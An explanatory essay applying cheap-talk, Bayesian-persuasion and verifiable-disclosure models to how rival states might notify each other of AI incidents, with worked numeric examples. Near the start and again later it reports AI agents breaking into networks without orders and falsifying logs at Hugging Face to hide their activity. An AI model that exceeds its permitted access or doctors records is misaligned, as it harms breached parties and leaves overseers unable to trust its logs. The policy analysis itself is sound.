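# Precommitted disclosure rules and discretionary warnings about AI incidents between rival states

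## How does a precommitted disclosure rule differ from a discretionary warning?

A government that learns of a dangerous AI incident on its own soil may want to warn other governments, including rivals. Officials can decide whether to tell anyone after they find out what happened, in which case any message they send is a discretionary warning. Alternatively, the government can adopt a precommitted disclosure rule, which specifies in advance which events lead to which notices. The observable condition that sets off a notice is called a trigger. Economists who study communication call the party that may know something the sender and the party that has to respond the receiver, and here both are states.

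Suppose officials learn that an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little human supervision) developed in their country is breaking into foreign computer networks without orders, including some in a rival state. They can call the rival, or shut the agent down, say nothing, and hope that nobody traces it. VOA described two recent breaches that resemble this scenario. In the first, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

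Australia is a US ally. If the portal had been Chinese, it is unclear how Washington could have assured Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution makes the same point in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, saying that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. If the target were a nuclear command network, leaders could have minutes to decide, and attribution usually takes far longer. After the CIA and at least two other US agencies found a breach of unclassified data, investigators had still not confirmed a culprit when The Straits Times published *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*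 (2026).

So a warning would be useful, but the rival has a reason to doubt it and a separate reason to doubt that silence means there has been no incident.

A warning may be an attempt to slow the rival down. If officials say "our agent escaped, and yours could too", the receiver's most drastic precaution is to pause its own AI programme, and the sender gains from that pause whether or not the danger is real. Suspicion of such motives came up readily in public debate in September 2026. When Dario Amodei, who heads the US company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, the state-owned newspaper China Daily called the push "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down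 and those who refused were trying to contain China. There was suspicion in the US too, where President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said that people who warned of it might be playing into China's hands, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

These quarrels were about the speed of the AI industry, and mostly about statements by company executives. A notice from one government to another about a particular intrusion might be received better. But the China Daily editorial objected to the motive of the people giving the warning, and on the day it appeared, a Chinese standards body published a framework that raised one of Amodei's own concerns, that AI systems were starting to improve themselves. A government's motive for sending a notice could be questioned in the same way, however accurate the notice was.

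A government that has lost control of an agent has reasons to keep quiet, because admitting it would reveal what its laboratories can build, embarrass the government, and perhaps invite retaliation. A rival state that hears nothing therefore can't conclude that nothing happened. The government's own officials may also not know about the incident yet, a possibility raised by the falsified logs at Hugging Face.

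### What a message does to belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what each suspicion costs. The receiver starts with a prior, its probability that there is a hazard before it hears anything. It ends with a posterior, its probability after a message or a silence. For a warning,

P(hazard | warning) = P(warning | hazard) × P(hazard) ÷ P(warning).

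This is how often the hazard is real when the receiver hears a warning.

In a hypothetical 100 weeks, 10 contain a hazard, so the prior is 10 percent. A fairly candid sender warns in 8 of those 10 weeks and mistakenly in 18 of the 90 safe ones. Its false alarm rate, the probability of a notice when there is no hazard, is therefore 20 percent. The receiver hears 26 warnings, 8 of them real, so its posterior probability of a hazard is 8/26, or about 31 percent, after a warning and 2/74, or about 3 percent, after silence.

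Now let the receiver suspect exaggeration and put the false alarm rate at 60 percent. The same warning is then one of 62, and the posterior is 8/62, or 13 percent, hardly above the prior. Or let it suspect concealment: it thinks that the sender never raises a false alarm but admits only 2 hazards in 10. Silence then leaves a posterior of 8/98, about 8 percent, and reassures nobody. (A warning from such a reluctant sender would be entirely believable. The two suspicions do different damage.)

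The receiver's response depends on its action threshold, the lowest posterior probability of a hazard at which a precaution is worthwhile. If ignoring a real hazard does three times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, the threshold is 25 percent, because at that probability the expected losses from acting and not acting are equal. The candid sender's warning raises the probability above this threshold, but the suspected exaggerator's warning doesn't, even in the weeks when it is true.

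A sender's warnings can also alarm the receiver only if its silences are reassuring, because the receiver's posterior, averaged over everything it might hear, must equal its prior. Here, 26 weeks at 31 percent and 74 weeks at just under 3 percent average out to 10 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a set of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible, and they prove that Bayes' rule puts no other restriction on the beliefs a sender can bring about.

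To do the calculation, the receiver needs two numbers: how often this sender warns when there is a hazard, and how often it warns when there is none. With a discretionary warning, the receiver has to guess both from the sender's motives, and a rival will guess uncharitably. A precommitted disclosure rule gives the receiver both numbers in advance, because the rule and how well its trigger detects hazards determine them. This helps only if the receiver believes the sender will follow the rule.

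### Three kinds of communication

Economists have three standard models of a sender who wants to influence a receiver. The models differ in whether the receiver can check the message and whether the sender committed itself before learning the facts.

If the answer to both is no, the message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it, the receiver can't check it, and it binds nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the original analysis, shows that in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) the sender divides the range of possible facts into parts and reports only which part contains the truth. An official who knows exactly how far an intrusion has spread would say only "serious" or "minor". How much the sender reveals depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare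 lecture notes on cheap talk, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if the parties have common interests, while in a zero-sum game they do no better than if the messages were meaningless. Rival states with AI programmes fall between these cases, because both lose from an accidental war but each wants the technical lead.

A discretionary warning is hard to make credible when the sender wants the rival to slow down whatever the facts are. If a particular wording did persuade the rival, the sender would use it routinely, whether or not there was a hazard. The wording would then carry no information, and a rational rival would ignore it.

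Verifiable disclosure is communication in which the sender may withhold evidence but can't forge it. Grossman and Milgrom each developed the idea in 1981 papers, and Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats it and cheap talk as opposite ends of a continuum. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models a message as a set of possible states of the world, and the sender may use only sets that contain the true one. If the number of foreign networks is forty, an official could say "between one and fifty" but not "fewer than ten". In an AI incident, the evidence might be server logs or a copy of the intruding program. The assumption that nobody can forge such evidence is strong, given what the agents did to the logs at Hugging Face.

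Bayesian persuasion is the theory of a sender who commits in advance to how messages depend on the facts, and a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule. In Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019), the sender first chooses a rule that links facts to messages, and the receiver sees the rule. Then chance determines the facts, the rule produces a message, and the receiver acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow's key assumption is that the sender "cannot distort or conceal information" once the result is in.

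The receiver can use the rule to interpret the sender's messages only if it knows what the rule is. A secret protocol doesn't help the rival do this, however strictly officials follow it. In this theory, the sender also chooses the rule to suit itself, so it may well commit to one that tells the receiver only part of the truth.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) puts cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion into one framework. The sender publicly announces a rule, learns the facts, and then privately gets a chance to revise the rule. The rule reliability is the probability that the message comes from the announced rule and not from a revision that an official chose after the event. It is zero for cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, and one for Bayesian persuasion.

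| | Sender chooses the message after learning the facts | Sender fixed the rule beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver cannot check the message | Cheap talk | Bayesian persuasion |
| Sender may withhold but cannot forge | Verifiable disclosure | In theory, as informative as Bayesian persuasion |

A discretionary warning belongs in the middle column, and the evidence that comes with it determines whether it goes in the upper or lower row. A precommitted disclosure rule is meant to reach the right-hand column. How close it gets depends on rule reliability, which will be less than one in any real arrangement.

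In the literature's examples, something outside the sender holds it to its rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender is a prosecutor who chooses which tests to order and must report the results to a judge. Kamenica notes that the US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that a prosecutor who withholds evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. He also gives the example of a school that grades many students under a policy that employers know. A state that hides an AI incident from a rival has no such court above it, and serious incidents may be too few for the rival to learn the state's policy from the results.

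### What "automatic" can mean

People who want notices to be automatic may have quite different arrangements in mind, and these leave different amounts of choice with officials.

The loosest form of precommitment is a legal duty to report. A treaty might require each party to notify the other of any serious AI incident "without delay." But somebody still has to decide whether an escaped AI agent counts as serious, and what "without delay" allows during an investigation. An official who would rather not report can often interpret the treaty so that no report is due.

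A mechanical trigger with a deadline removes most of that discretion. It names an event that two people looking at the same records would agree on, and sets a time limit for reporting it. For example, if an agent running in a domestic data centre gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other country, the first state must notify the other within 24 hours of detection. Officials can still break the rule or deliberately avoid looking for incidents. But they can't justify withholding a notice by saying they judged the incident not serious enough, and the deadline makes a late notice easy to identify.

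A data feed sends readings from monitoring equipment at the data centre straight to the other state, so no official handles the message or decides whether to send a warning. People still use discretion earlier, when they decide where engineers put the equipment, what it measures and who can switch it off.

Experts who spoke to VOA about a possible notification mechanism suggested conditions that leave some room for judgement. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which comes close to a mechanical test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that disables a hospital. Chan's condition requires someone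 to judge what counts as grave, and the damage may become apparent too late for a warning to help.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. A notice would then pass from company to government and from government to rival, and the rule can be no more reliable than the weaker of these two steps. Even a strict rule for notifying the rival can't take effect if a company's lawyers decide that an incident wasn't serious and the company doesn't report it.

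A hotline is a channel for messages and does not settle whether anyone has to send one. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline over which one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Such a call would arrive quickly, but without evidence or a prior rule the other government would have little reason to believe it. The call might also go unanswered. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer their American counterparts' calls about a Chinese balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the investor Stephen Wu has asked whether its text defines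 an "incident". This matters because without a definition there is nothing to trigger a notice. A disclosure rule could work without a hotline, by ordinary diplomatic note, if the deadline allowed enough time.

This raises two separate questions. The first is whether a state's warnings would be more credible if a rule really did bind it. This question concerns how the receiver reasons, and both mathematics and laboratory experiments can address it. The second is whether a state can bind itself at all, when the notice will embarrass the officials who must send it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume full commitment to study its consequences. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) recounts various ways later economists have relaxed that assumption, and in some of their models the sender loses part of the benefit of commitment. A government that announces a rule but stays free to ignore it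 has made a promise about its future messages, and a rival has no more reason to believe the promise than to believe the messages.

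## Why can a rule fixed in advance make a warning, or a silence, believable?

Assume for now that a disclosure rule binds, so that it dictates every notice and every silence. The rival should then believe what it hears, even though it knows that the officials who wrote the rule may have designed it to serve their own state. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with an example about a prosecutor and a judge.

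The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both put the probability of guilt at 30 percent before the investigation. If the judge learned nothing more, she would always acquit. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor can raise that to 60 by ordering tests that incriminate every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of every 100 defendants, the tests then incriminate 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A defendant with an incriminating result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts, although she knows that the prosecutor picked the tests to get convictions.

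When the judge thinks the odds of guilt are even, she is right. The prosecutor controls only how the tests sort the defendants, and he uses them to group as many innocent people with the guilty as the judge will tolerate.

### A sender who wants the rival to take precautions

A hazard warning can have the same structure. Suppose that each week there is a 20 percent chance that an AI agent from the sender's country is about to spread into the receiver's data centres. If it does and the receiver is unprepared, the receiver loses 100. The receiver can instead disconnect its data centres for the week, which prevents this loss but causes a loss of 50. The action threshold is the loss from disconnecting divided by the loss it prevents, here 50/100, or 0.5. With only the prior of 0.2, the receiver does nothing and loses 20 a week on average, which is better than losing 50 every week. Bolton and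 Katok (2018) ran laboratory experiments with a game of this kind in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*.

The sender wants the receiver to disconnect every week, whether or not there is a hazard, because that slows the receiver's own AI programme. Cheap talk would not persuade the receiver, because a sender with that motive would use any persuasive wording every week, and the receiver's probability would stay at 0.2. Likewise, if the prosecutor could make only bare assertions, the only equilibrium outcome would be that the judge ignores him and always acquits, according to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024).

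Suppose the sender commits to a rule in advance. It should warn of every real hazard, because each such warning produces a precaution and makes the other warnings more believable. It then has to choose how often to send false alarms. In 100 weeks there are 20 real warnings, and the receiver will act on a warning only if at least half of all warnings are real. The sender can therefore send up to 20 false alarms, which is 25 percent of the 80 safe weeks. At that limit, the receiver gets warnings in 40 weeks out of 100, puts the chance that each one is real at exactly 0.5, and disconnects every time.

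No other rule does better. Whatever messages the sender uses, the receiver acts only when its posterior probability of a hazard is at least 0.5, so at least half of the weeks in which it acts must contain a hazard. Only 20 weeks contain one, so the receiver can't act in more than 40.

When the posterior is exactly 50 percent, the receiver is indifferent between acting and not acting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it does what the sender prefers. This assumption makes little difference. With a false alarm rate of 24 percent, the posterior after a warning is 51 percent, so the receiver strictly prefers to act, and the sender loses less than one precaution in 100 weeks.

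What the sender gives up is the freedom to warn in the other 60 weeks. In each of them it would like to send one more warning, and if it could, the receiver would stop listening to any of them. (Officials don't need to toss a coin to produce false alarms at a fixed rate. A broad trigger does the job, for example one that fires on any unexplained traffic leaving a data centre, some of which will be harmless. Kamenica makes a similar point about schools, whose grades may look random with respect to ability because they also reflect attendance.)

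The calculation generalises. Let p be the prior, t the action threshold, d the share of real hazards that set off a warning, and f the false alarm rate. The receiver acts on a warning as long as

f ≤ d × p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t.

With p = 0.2, t = 0.5 and d = 1, the ceiling is 0.25, and with the judge's prior of 0.3 it is 3/7. If the trigger misses one hazard in five, the ceiling in the hazard game falls to 0.2, because there are fewer real warnings to offset the false ones. If the formula gives a number above 1, the receiver's prior is already high enough for it to act on every warning, even from a sender who warns every week.

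The rarity of the hazard matters most. If it occurs in 2 weeks out of 100, even a detector that catches every hazard can have a false alarm rate of only about 2 percent. Reducing the cost of the precaution from 50 to 10 lowers the threshold to 0.1 and raises that limit to about 18 percent. A treaty that requires only a small first response, such as checking some logs, can therefore use a much noisier trigger than one that requires the receiver to shut down its data centres.

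A sender that sets its false alarm rate right at the ceiling also takes a risk, because the receiver judges warnings by its own prior. If the sender puts the chance of a hazard at 20 percent and the receiver at only 10 percent, a false alarm rate of 25 percent means that a warning raises the receiver's estimate to just 31 percent, so it ignores every warning, including the real ones.

Bolton and Katok's results suggest that people may trust such warnings even less than the arithmetic justifies. Students played 100 rounds, each time choosing between a sure cost and the risk of losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both. When the forecast changed which choice was best, more players switched if they saw a probability than if they saw only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms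 make people less willing to heed later ones. The forecaster had no stake in what the players chose, so a rival state's bare warnings would probably do worse. Forecasts that combined a recommendation with a probability had most of the benefits of each. A notice could do the same by giving the known error rate of its trigger.

### Bargaining over the false alarm rate

The warnings are believable and the receiver is right to act on them, but it may gain nothing from them. Without information, it never prepares and loses 100 in 20 weeks out of 100, an average of 20 a week. Under the sender's best rule, it prepares in 40 weeks, losing 50 each time, and no hazard occurs in the weeks without a warning, so its average loss is again 20 and the sender keeps the entire benefit. Full disclosure would cut the average loss to 10, because the receiver would prepare only in the 20 weeks that contain a hazard.

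So a receiver that is offered a rule should care about the rule's false alarm rate as well as whether the sender will follow it. For a false alarm rate f up to the ceiling of 25 percent, the receiver's average weekly loss is 10 + 40f. At a rate of 10 percent, the receiver loses an average of 14 a week, and the sender still gets it to take precautions in 28 weeks out of 100.

The receiver has some leverage, because the sender gains even from a rule with no false alarms. Kamenica and Lin consider a prosecutor who may only use tests whose result is fully determined by whether the defendant is guilty. He would choose tests that reveal the truth, because they get him convictions 30 percent of the time and cheap talk gets him none. A sender in the hazard game who had to choose between full disclosure and no rule would likewise choose full disclosure, which gets 20 precautions in 100 weeks.

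Kamenica and Gentzkow add that if the receiver could also commit in advance, it could vow to ignore anything short of certainty and so force full disclosure. The receiver would lose nothing by carrying out that threat against the sender's best rule, because a warning then means a 50 percent chance of a hazard, and at that level the receiver's expected loss is the same whether it acts or not. But it loses more by carrying out the threat as the sender lowers its false alarm rate. If the rate is 10 percent, a warning means a 71 percent chance of a hazard, and the receiver loses about 21 on average by ignoring it. The two sides would probably settle on a rate between the sender's best and zero, but the theory doesn't determine which.

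The timing of the agreement also matters, because better intelligence helps the receiver only if the treaty has already fixed the false alarm rate. Suppose the receiver can use its own intelligence sources to recognise half of the false alarms. Under the 25 percent rule it then disconnects in 30 weeks instead of 40, and its average loss falls from 20 to 15. But a sender who knows about the checking and can still choose the rule will double the false alarm rate to 50 percent. The receiver then recognises 20 of the 40 false alarms, so it is back to disconnecting in 40 weeks, with an average loss of 20.

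### A sender who wants the rival to stay calm

A government that has lost control of an AI agent may well want the receiver not to react at all instead, since the receiver's precautions might include cutting off the sender's companies or putting forces on alert. Suppose the possible losses are the same as before, but the receiver is already suspicious and puts the probability of a hazard at 0.6. It now takes precautions every week and loses 50, because doing nothing would lose it 60 on average. The sender can't talk it out of this, because it would give the same assurance every week, whether or not there was a hazard. The receiver learns nothing from silence either.

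A rule that makes the sender report some hazards makes its silence stronger evidence of safety. In an example with 100 weeks, 60 have a hazard and 40 are safe. The sender is silent in all 40 safe weeks, and the receiver takes no precautions during a silence if at least half of the silent weeks are safe. The sender can therefore stay silent in 40 of the hazardous weeks if it reports the other 20, so reporting one third of hazards is enough to make silence believable. The receiver then takes no precautions in 80 of the 100 weeks, compared with only 40 if the sender reported every hazard.

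The receiver again gains nothing. It pays 50 in the 20 weeks with a notice and loses 100 in the 40 weeks in which silence hid a hazard, which averages out to the 50 that it was paying before. Full disclosure would bring this down to 30. A government that dreads an unprepared disaster more than these numbers imply would also ask for more than one third. In general, the smallest share of hazards that the sender must report is

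1 − (1 − p)/p × t/(1 − t).

If the loss is 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the minimum share rises to 78 percent. The minimum share also rises with suspicion. At a prior of 0.9 and the original threshold, the sender has to report 89 percent of its hazards and in return gets only 20 quiet weeks in 100.

Something similar happens in the model of press censorship in *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015). A ruler decides which bad news to suppress, and citizens who see no news suspect that he has suppressed some. When he decides whether to suppress a particular story, he weighs the damage it would do, but he doesn't consider that citizens would find the absence of news more reassuring if he generally suppressed less. Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that he would always do better if he could commit to censoring slightly less than he otherwise would.

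A promised alarm can also make it safe to wait. In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) study people who must decide when to attack a regime, as depositors decide when to run on a bank. Disaster may come because the regime is weak, or only because everyone panics. If a designer promises a prompt alert whenever disaster is coming, the only reasonable course is to wait for the alert and follow it, and the panics disappear. Unlike the hazard game, their model has many players who fear one another's moves. But a government considering acting first because it might hear of trouble too late has a similar reason to wait if it knows a notice would arrive in time.

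With the prior back at 0.2, the receiver takes no precautions, which is what this sender wants, so no rule can improve the sender's outcome. A notice that the receiver believed could only prompt a precaution, and full disclosure would prompt 20 of them in 100 weeks. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that a sender gains nothing from persuasion if it has no information it would want to share, given what the receiver would do without it.

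| Sender's aim and receiver's prior | Communication | Weeks in 100 that go the sender's way | Receiver's average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions, prior 0.2 | Cheap talk | 0 | 20 |
| | Sender's best rule | 40 | 20 |
| | Full disclosure | 20 | 10 |
| No precautions, prior 0.6 | Cheap talk | 0 | 50 |
| | Sender's best rule | 80 | 50 |
| | Full disclosure | 40 | 30 |
| No precautions, prior 0.2 | Cheap talk | 100 | 20 |
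| | Sender's best rule (never report) | 100 | 20 |
| | Full disclosure | 80 | 10 |

So a state that wants to be left alone has a reason to sign only if its rival already suspects it. A state that wants its rival to be more careful gains from a rule only when the rival is complacent. Bank regulation offers a loose parallel. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2015) finds that a regulator should disclose nothing about banks in normal times and something in bad times, when silence could make the market break down. But the regulator stays silent in normal times for a different reason, which is that disclosure would destroy the banks' opportunities to share risks with one another.

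The result about unsuspected states is less firm than it looks in the table, because it depends on the receiver having only two options and a sharp threshold between them. At a prior of 0.2 the receiver already does nothing, so a more reassuring silence can't make it do less. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, the chance of revolt falls a little with every improvement in what citizens believe, so the ruler gains from somewhat more openness however secure he is. If a rival's watchfulness also changes gradually with its beliefs, even a trusted state might gain something from a rule.

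Suspicion also changes over time, and a state may sign before it knows how much its rival will suspect it. Suppose the rival's prior is 0.2 in trusting weeks and 0.6 in suspicious ones, and the sender must follow one rule throughout. A rule to report a third of all hazards prompts about 7 extra precautions by the rival in 100 trusting weeks and spares the sender 80 in 100 suspicious ones. That rule is worth signing if more than one week in 13 is suspicious, while full disclosure is worth signing only if more than a third are.

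Rival states might also trade, since each is both a sender and a receiver. Even a trusted state could accept full disclosure in return for the same from the other side. At a prior of 0.2 on both sides, it would save 10 a week as a receiver. As a sender, it would face the rival's precautions in 20 weeks out of 100. It gains from the trade if each of those precautions harms it by less than 50, the loss to the state that takes the precaution. Kamenica and Gentzkow leave side payments of this sort out of their model, so the table does too.

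Their sender also knows no more than the receiver when it chooses the rule. But a government may already know that its laboratories are careless, and its refusal to sign could then be a clue that they are. Kamenica mentions work by Perez-Richet and by Hedlund on senders who learn something before they choose.

### Reading the best rule off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method for finding the sender's best rule is called concavification. Kamenica recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it while consulting for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968. The worry was that American negotiating tactics might reveal facts about the US arsenal to the Soviets.

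The sender's payoff can be drawn as a graph, with the receiver's posterior along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the payoff up the side. For the sender who wants precautions, a precaution counts as 1 and inaction as 0. The payoff line stays at 0 until the posterior reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. A string stretched tightly over this line would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step at 0.5, then run level at height 1. The string traces the smallest concave curve that never falls below the payoff line, where "concave" means that the curve never sags below a straight line between two of its points.

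The string's height at the prior is the best payoff any rule can give the sender. At a prior of 0.2 the height is 0.4, which matches the 40 percent of weeks found earlier. The prosecutor's graph is identical because the judge's threshold is also 0.5. At the judge's prior of 0.3, the string's height is 0.6.

This works because the posteriors under any rule are Bayes plausible, meaning they average back to the prior, and the sender's expected payoff is the same weighted average of the graph's heights at those posteriors. With two posteriors, the expected payoff lies directly above the prior, on the straight line joining their two points on the graph. The string marks the highest payoff that such lines can reach. Its sloping part touches the payoff graph at 0 and 0.5, so the best rule leaves the receiver with a belief of 0 after silence and 0.5 after a warning. The prior of 0.2 is two fifths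 of the way from 0 to 0.5, so the sender warns in two fifths of the weeks.

For the sender who wants calm, the graph is the mirror image. The payoff is 1 up to a posterior of 0.5 and 0 beyond it. The string runs along the top to 0.5, then slopes down to the bottom right corner. At a prior of 0.6, the string is at 0.8 and the payoff line is at 0, so the sender gains 0.8 from a rule. At 0.2, the string lies on the payoff line, so the sender gains nothing. The gap is widest just past the threshold and then closes, so a state gains more from binding itself when its rival only just distrusts it than when its rival is almost sure it is hiding something.

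If the sender wants the same reaction whatever the facts, a similar graph shows what it can get from cheap talk. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) cites a result by Lipnowski and Ravid for this case, in which a looser curve replaces the string. It is the smallest curve on or above the payoff line that is quasiconcave, meaning that it may rise and then fall but not fall and then rise again. Both step-shaped lines above already have that property, so the looser curve matches them exactly. Cheap talk therefore gives these senders no more than saying nothing would, and the whole distance from the payoff line up to the string is the value of commitment.

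The drawing is practical only when there are two or three possible states of the world. Real incidents vary in many ways at once, and for those the method gives general properties of the best rule but not the rule itself.

### When cheap talk is enough

A sender doesn't need a rule if it has no wish to mislead. In the hazard game, this is the case if the sender wants the receiver to take precautions when there is a hazard and not otherwise, even if the two states' interests differ in other ways.

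Suppose the sender gains 10 whenever the receiver disconnects its data centres, but a false alarm also disrupts business between the two countries and costs the sender 15. The sender then won't raise false alarms. If it would also rather have the receiver prepared for a real hazard, perhaps because it would have to pay for part of the damage, it will warn truthfully without any commitment, and the receiver can believe it. If the disruption cost the sender only 5, it would raise an alarm every week, and the receiver would ignore the alarms. When the receiver has only two possible reactions, a small change in interests can move a pair of states from fully truthful warnings to warnings that carry no information.

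Kamenica and Lin give a more general test, based on the rule the sender would choose if it could commit. If that rule always sends the same message when the facts are the same, then, except in unusual cases, the sender could do just as well with cheap talk. If the sender sometimes preferred to send one of the rule's other messages, it could have written the rule to send that message in the same circumstances, rarely enough that the receiver's responses didn't change, and done better. Since the rule was already the best available, the sender has no such preference and will follow the rule without being bound. If its best rule treats identical facts differently, as when the hazard game's sender warns in some safe weeks and not in others, then the sender does need commitment.

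Kamenica and Lin point out that a school that values being able to commit to a grading policy must prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in every relevant way. By the same reasoning, a state that is eager to bind itself to a rule of its own design would not freely choose a rule of simply telling the truth. Its rival can still benefit from that eagerness by accepting the commitment and bargaining over the rule's design.

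Kamenica and Lin calculate that with two possible reactions and many possible states of the world, commitment gives the sender no advantage over cheap talk for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. With three reactions, the share falls to 1 in 27. Both shares count every mathematically possible combination, including complete hostility and senders who are content with silence, so they aren't an estimate of how often real governments could trust each other's word.

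When the receiver can respond by degrees, as in the model of Sobel and Crawford, cheap talk loses its content more gradually as the two sides' interests diverge. Before learning the facts, even the sender would prefer the most informative equilibrium. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the sender can commit to a rule, closer interests can instead make its best rule less informative, because a receiver who is easier to sway needs less evidence.

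They also give an example in which the receiver does much better than in the hazard game. A lobbyist funds a study for a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The policy the lobbyist wants depends partly on the truth and partly on a fixed bias. The lobbyist's best study reveals everything if the truth has more than half the weight and nothing if it has less than half, whatever the size of the bias. If the same holds for AI incidents, a state that always wants its rival to be more careful than the rival would like might still choose full disclosure, as long as the amount of care it wants depends mostly on the actual danger.

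Even a well-intentioned sender may distort its warnings if it expects to give many of them. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* applies Bayesian persuasion to a public agency that tries to limit disasters, motivated by the World Health Organization's alerts to its member states. The agency needs people to respond to the current threat, but it also needs them to believe its information is accurate when the next one comes. It plays threats down when its reputation for accuracy is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high, and passes on everything it knows only when its reputation is moderate.

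## When does committing in advance add nothing or reveal less?

In the hazard game, the receiver could not check anything the sender told it, so it could rely only on the sender's rule. Real incidents usually leave evidence. If the sender can show that evidence, a rule may add nothing, and a rule the sender designs may leave the receiver knowing less than it would without one.

### Why silence looks bad when there is evidence

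Suppose both governments know that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory in the sender's country and may have entered some of the receiver's networks. The number it entered is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the sender has logs that prove the true number. Nobody can forge the logs, sharing them has no downside beyond revealing the number, and the receiver knows they exist. The sender wants the receiver to think the number is low, because the receiver will retaliate in proportion to its estimate. No rule requires the sender to share anything.

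If senders never shared their logs, the receiver would assume the average of 2 networks. A sender that can use its logs to prove 0 or 1 does better by sharing them. Once the receiver expects this, it takes silence to mean 2, 3 or 4 networks, an average of 3, so a sender with 2 shares its logs too. Silence then means 3 or 4, an average of 3.5, so a sender with 3 also shares. Only the sender with 4 stays silent, and the receiver learns as much from its silence as it would from its logs. Economists call this process unravelling.

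When a sender wants to alarm the receiver, the same steps run in the opposite order, starting with the worst incidents. The sender in the hazard game, who wants the receiver to disconnect its data centres every week, would show its logs in the 20 of every 100 weeks that contain a hazard. The receiver would disconnect in those weeks and ignore any alarm that came without logs. Its average loss would be 10 a week, instead of 20 under the sender's best rule.

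In this case, the receiver is better off if the sender can't commit. A sender that could commit would promise to send alerts without logs, following the rule that serves it best. Without a binding promise, the receiver would ignore such alerts, and the sender would have to prove its hazards one by one. A government that already gets logs from a rival should therefore be wary of a treaty that replaces them with alerts alone.

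People are often worse at interpreting silence than the theory assumes. Fréchette and colleagues review experiments in which senders of verifiable information withhold more than they should in equilibrium, and they cite Jin and co-authors (2020), who found that receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing. Outside the laboratory, Mathios (2000) documented a failure of unravelling for food nutrition labels, and Jin and Leslie (2003) did so for restaurant hygiene grades. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be more sceptical about anything left out, but receivers did not become more sceptical. An intelligence service may well be too suspicious of a rival's silence, but then it will also suspect concealment when the rival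 has nothing to disclose.

### When the receiver cannot tell whether there is evidence

Unravelling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has evidence to disclose. If the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has, a sender with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) traces the literature on this case to Dye (1985).

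Suppose that investigators recover usable logs after only half of all escapes. Of 100 escapes, 50 leave no logs, and the agents in those cases entered 2 networks on average. The other 50 divide evenly by the number of networks entered, with 10 escapes for each number from 0 to 4. If senders share logs that show 0, 1 or 2 and hide logs that show 3 or 4, the receiver hears nothing in 70 cases, and its estimate after silence is 170/70, or about 2.4 networks. A sender with 2 lowers the receiver's estimate by sharing its logs, while a sender with 3 keeps the estimate lower by hiding them. If investigators recover logs after 90 escapes in 100, the estimate after silence rises to about 3.3, so a sender with 3 will share its logs but a sender with 4 still won't. As log recovery improves, senders disclose the worst incidents last, although the receiver most needs to hear about those.

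An AI incident could fall on either side of this line. If the agent ran in a commercial data centre that keeps routine traffic records, the receiver knows that records exist, and a refusal to share them looks damning. But the agent may have falsified the records, as the agents at Hugging Face did. The records may also reveal what the sender's best models can do or where its defences are weak. A government that finds its records too revealing to share behaves just like one that has none, and the receiver can't distinguish either from one that is hiding a disaster.

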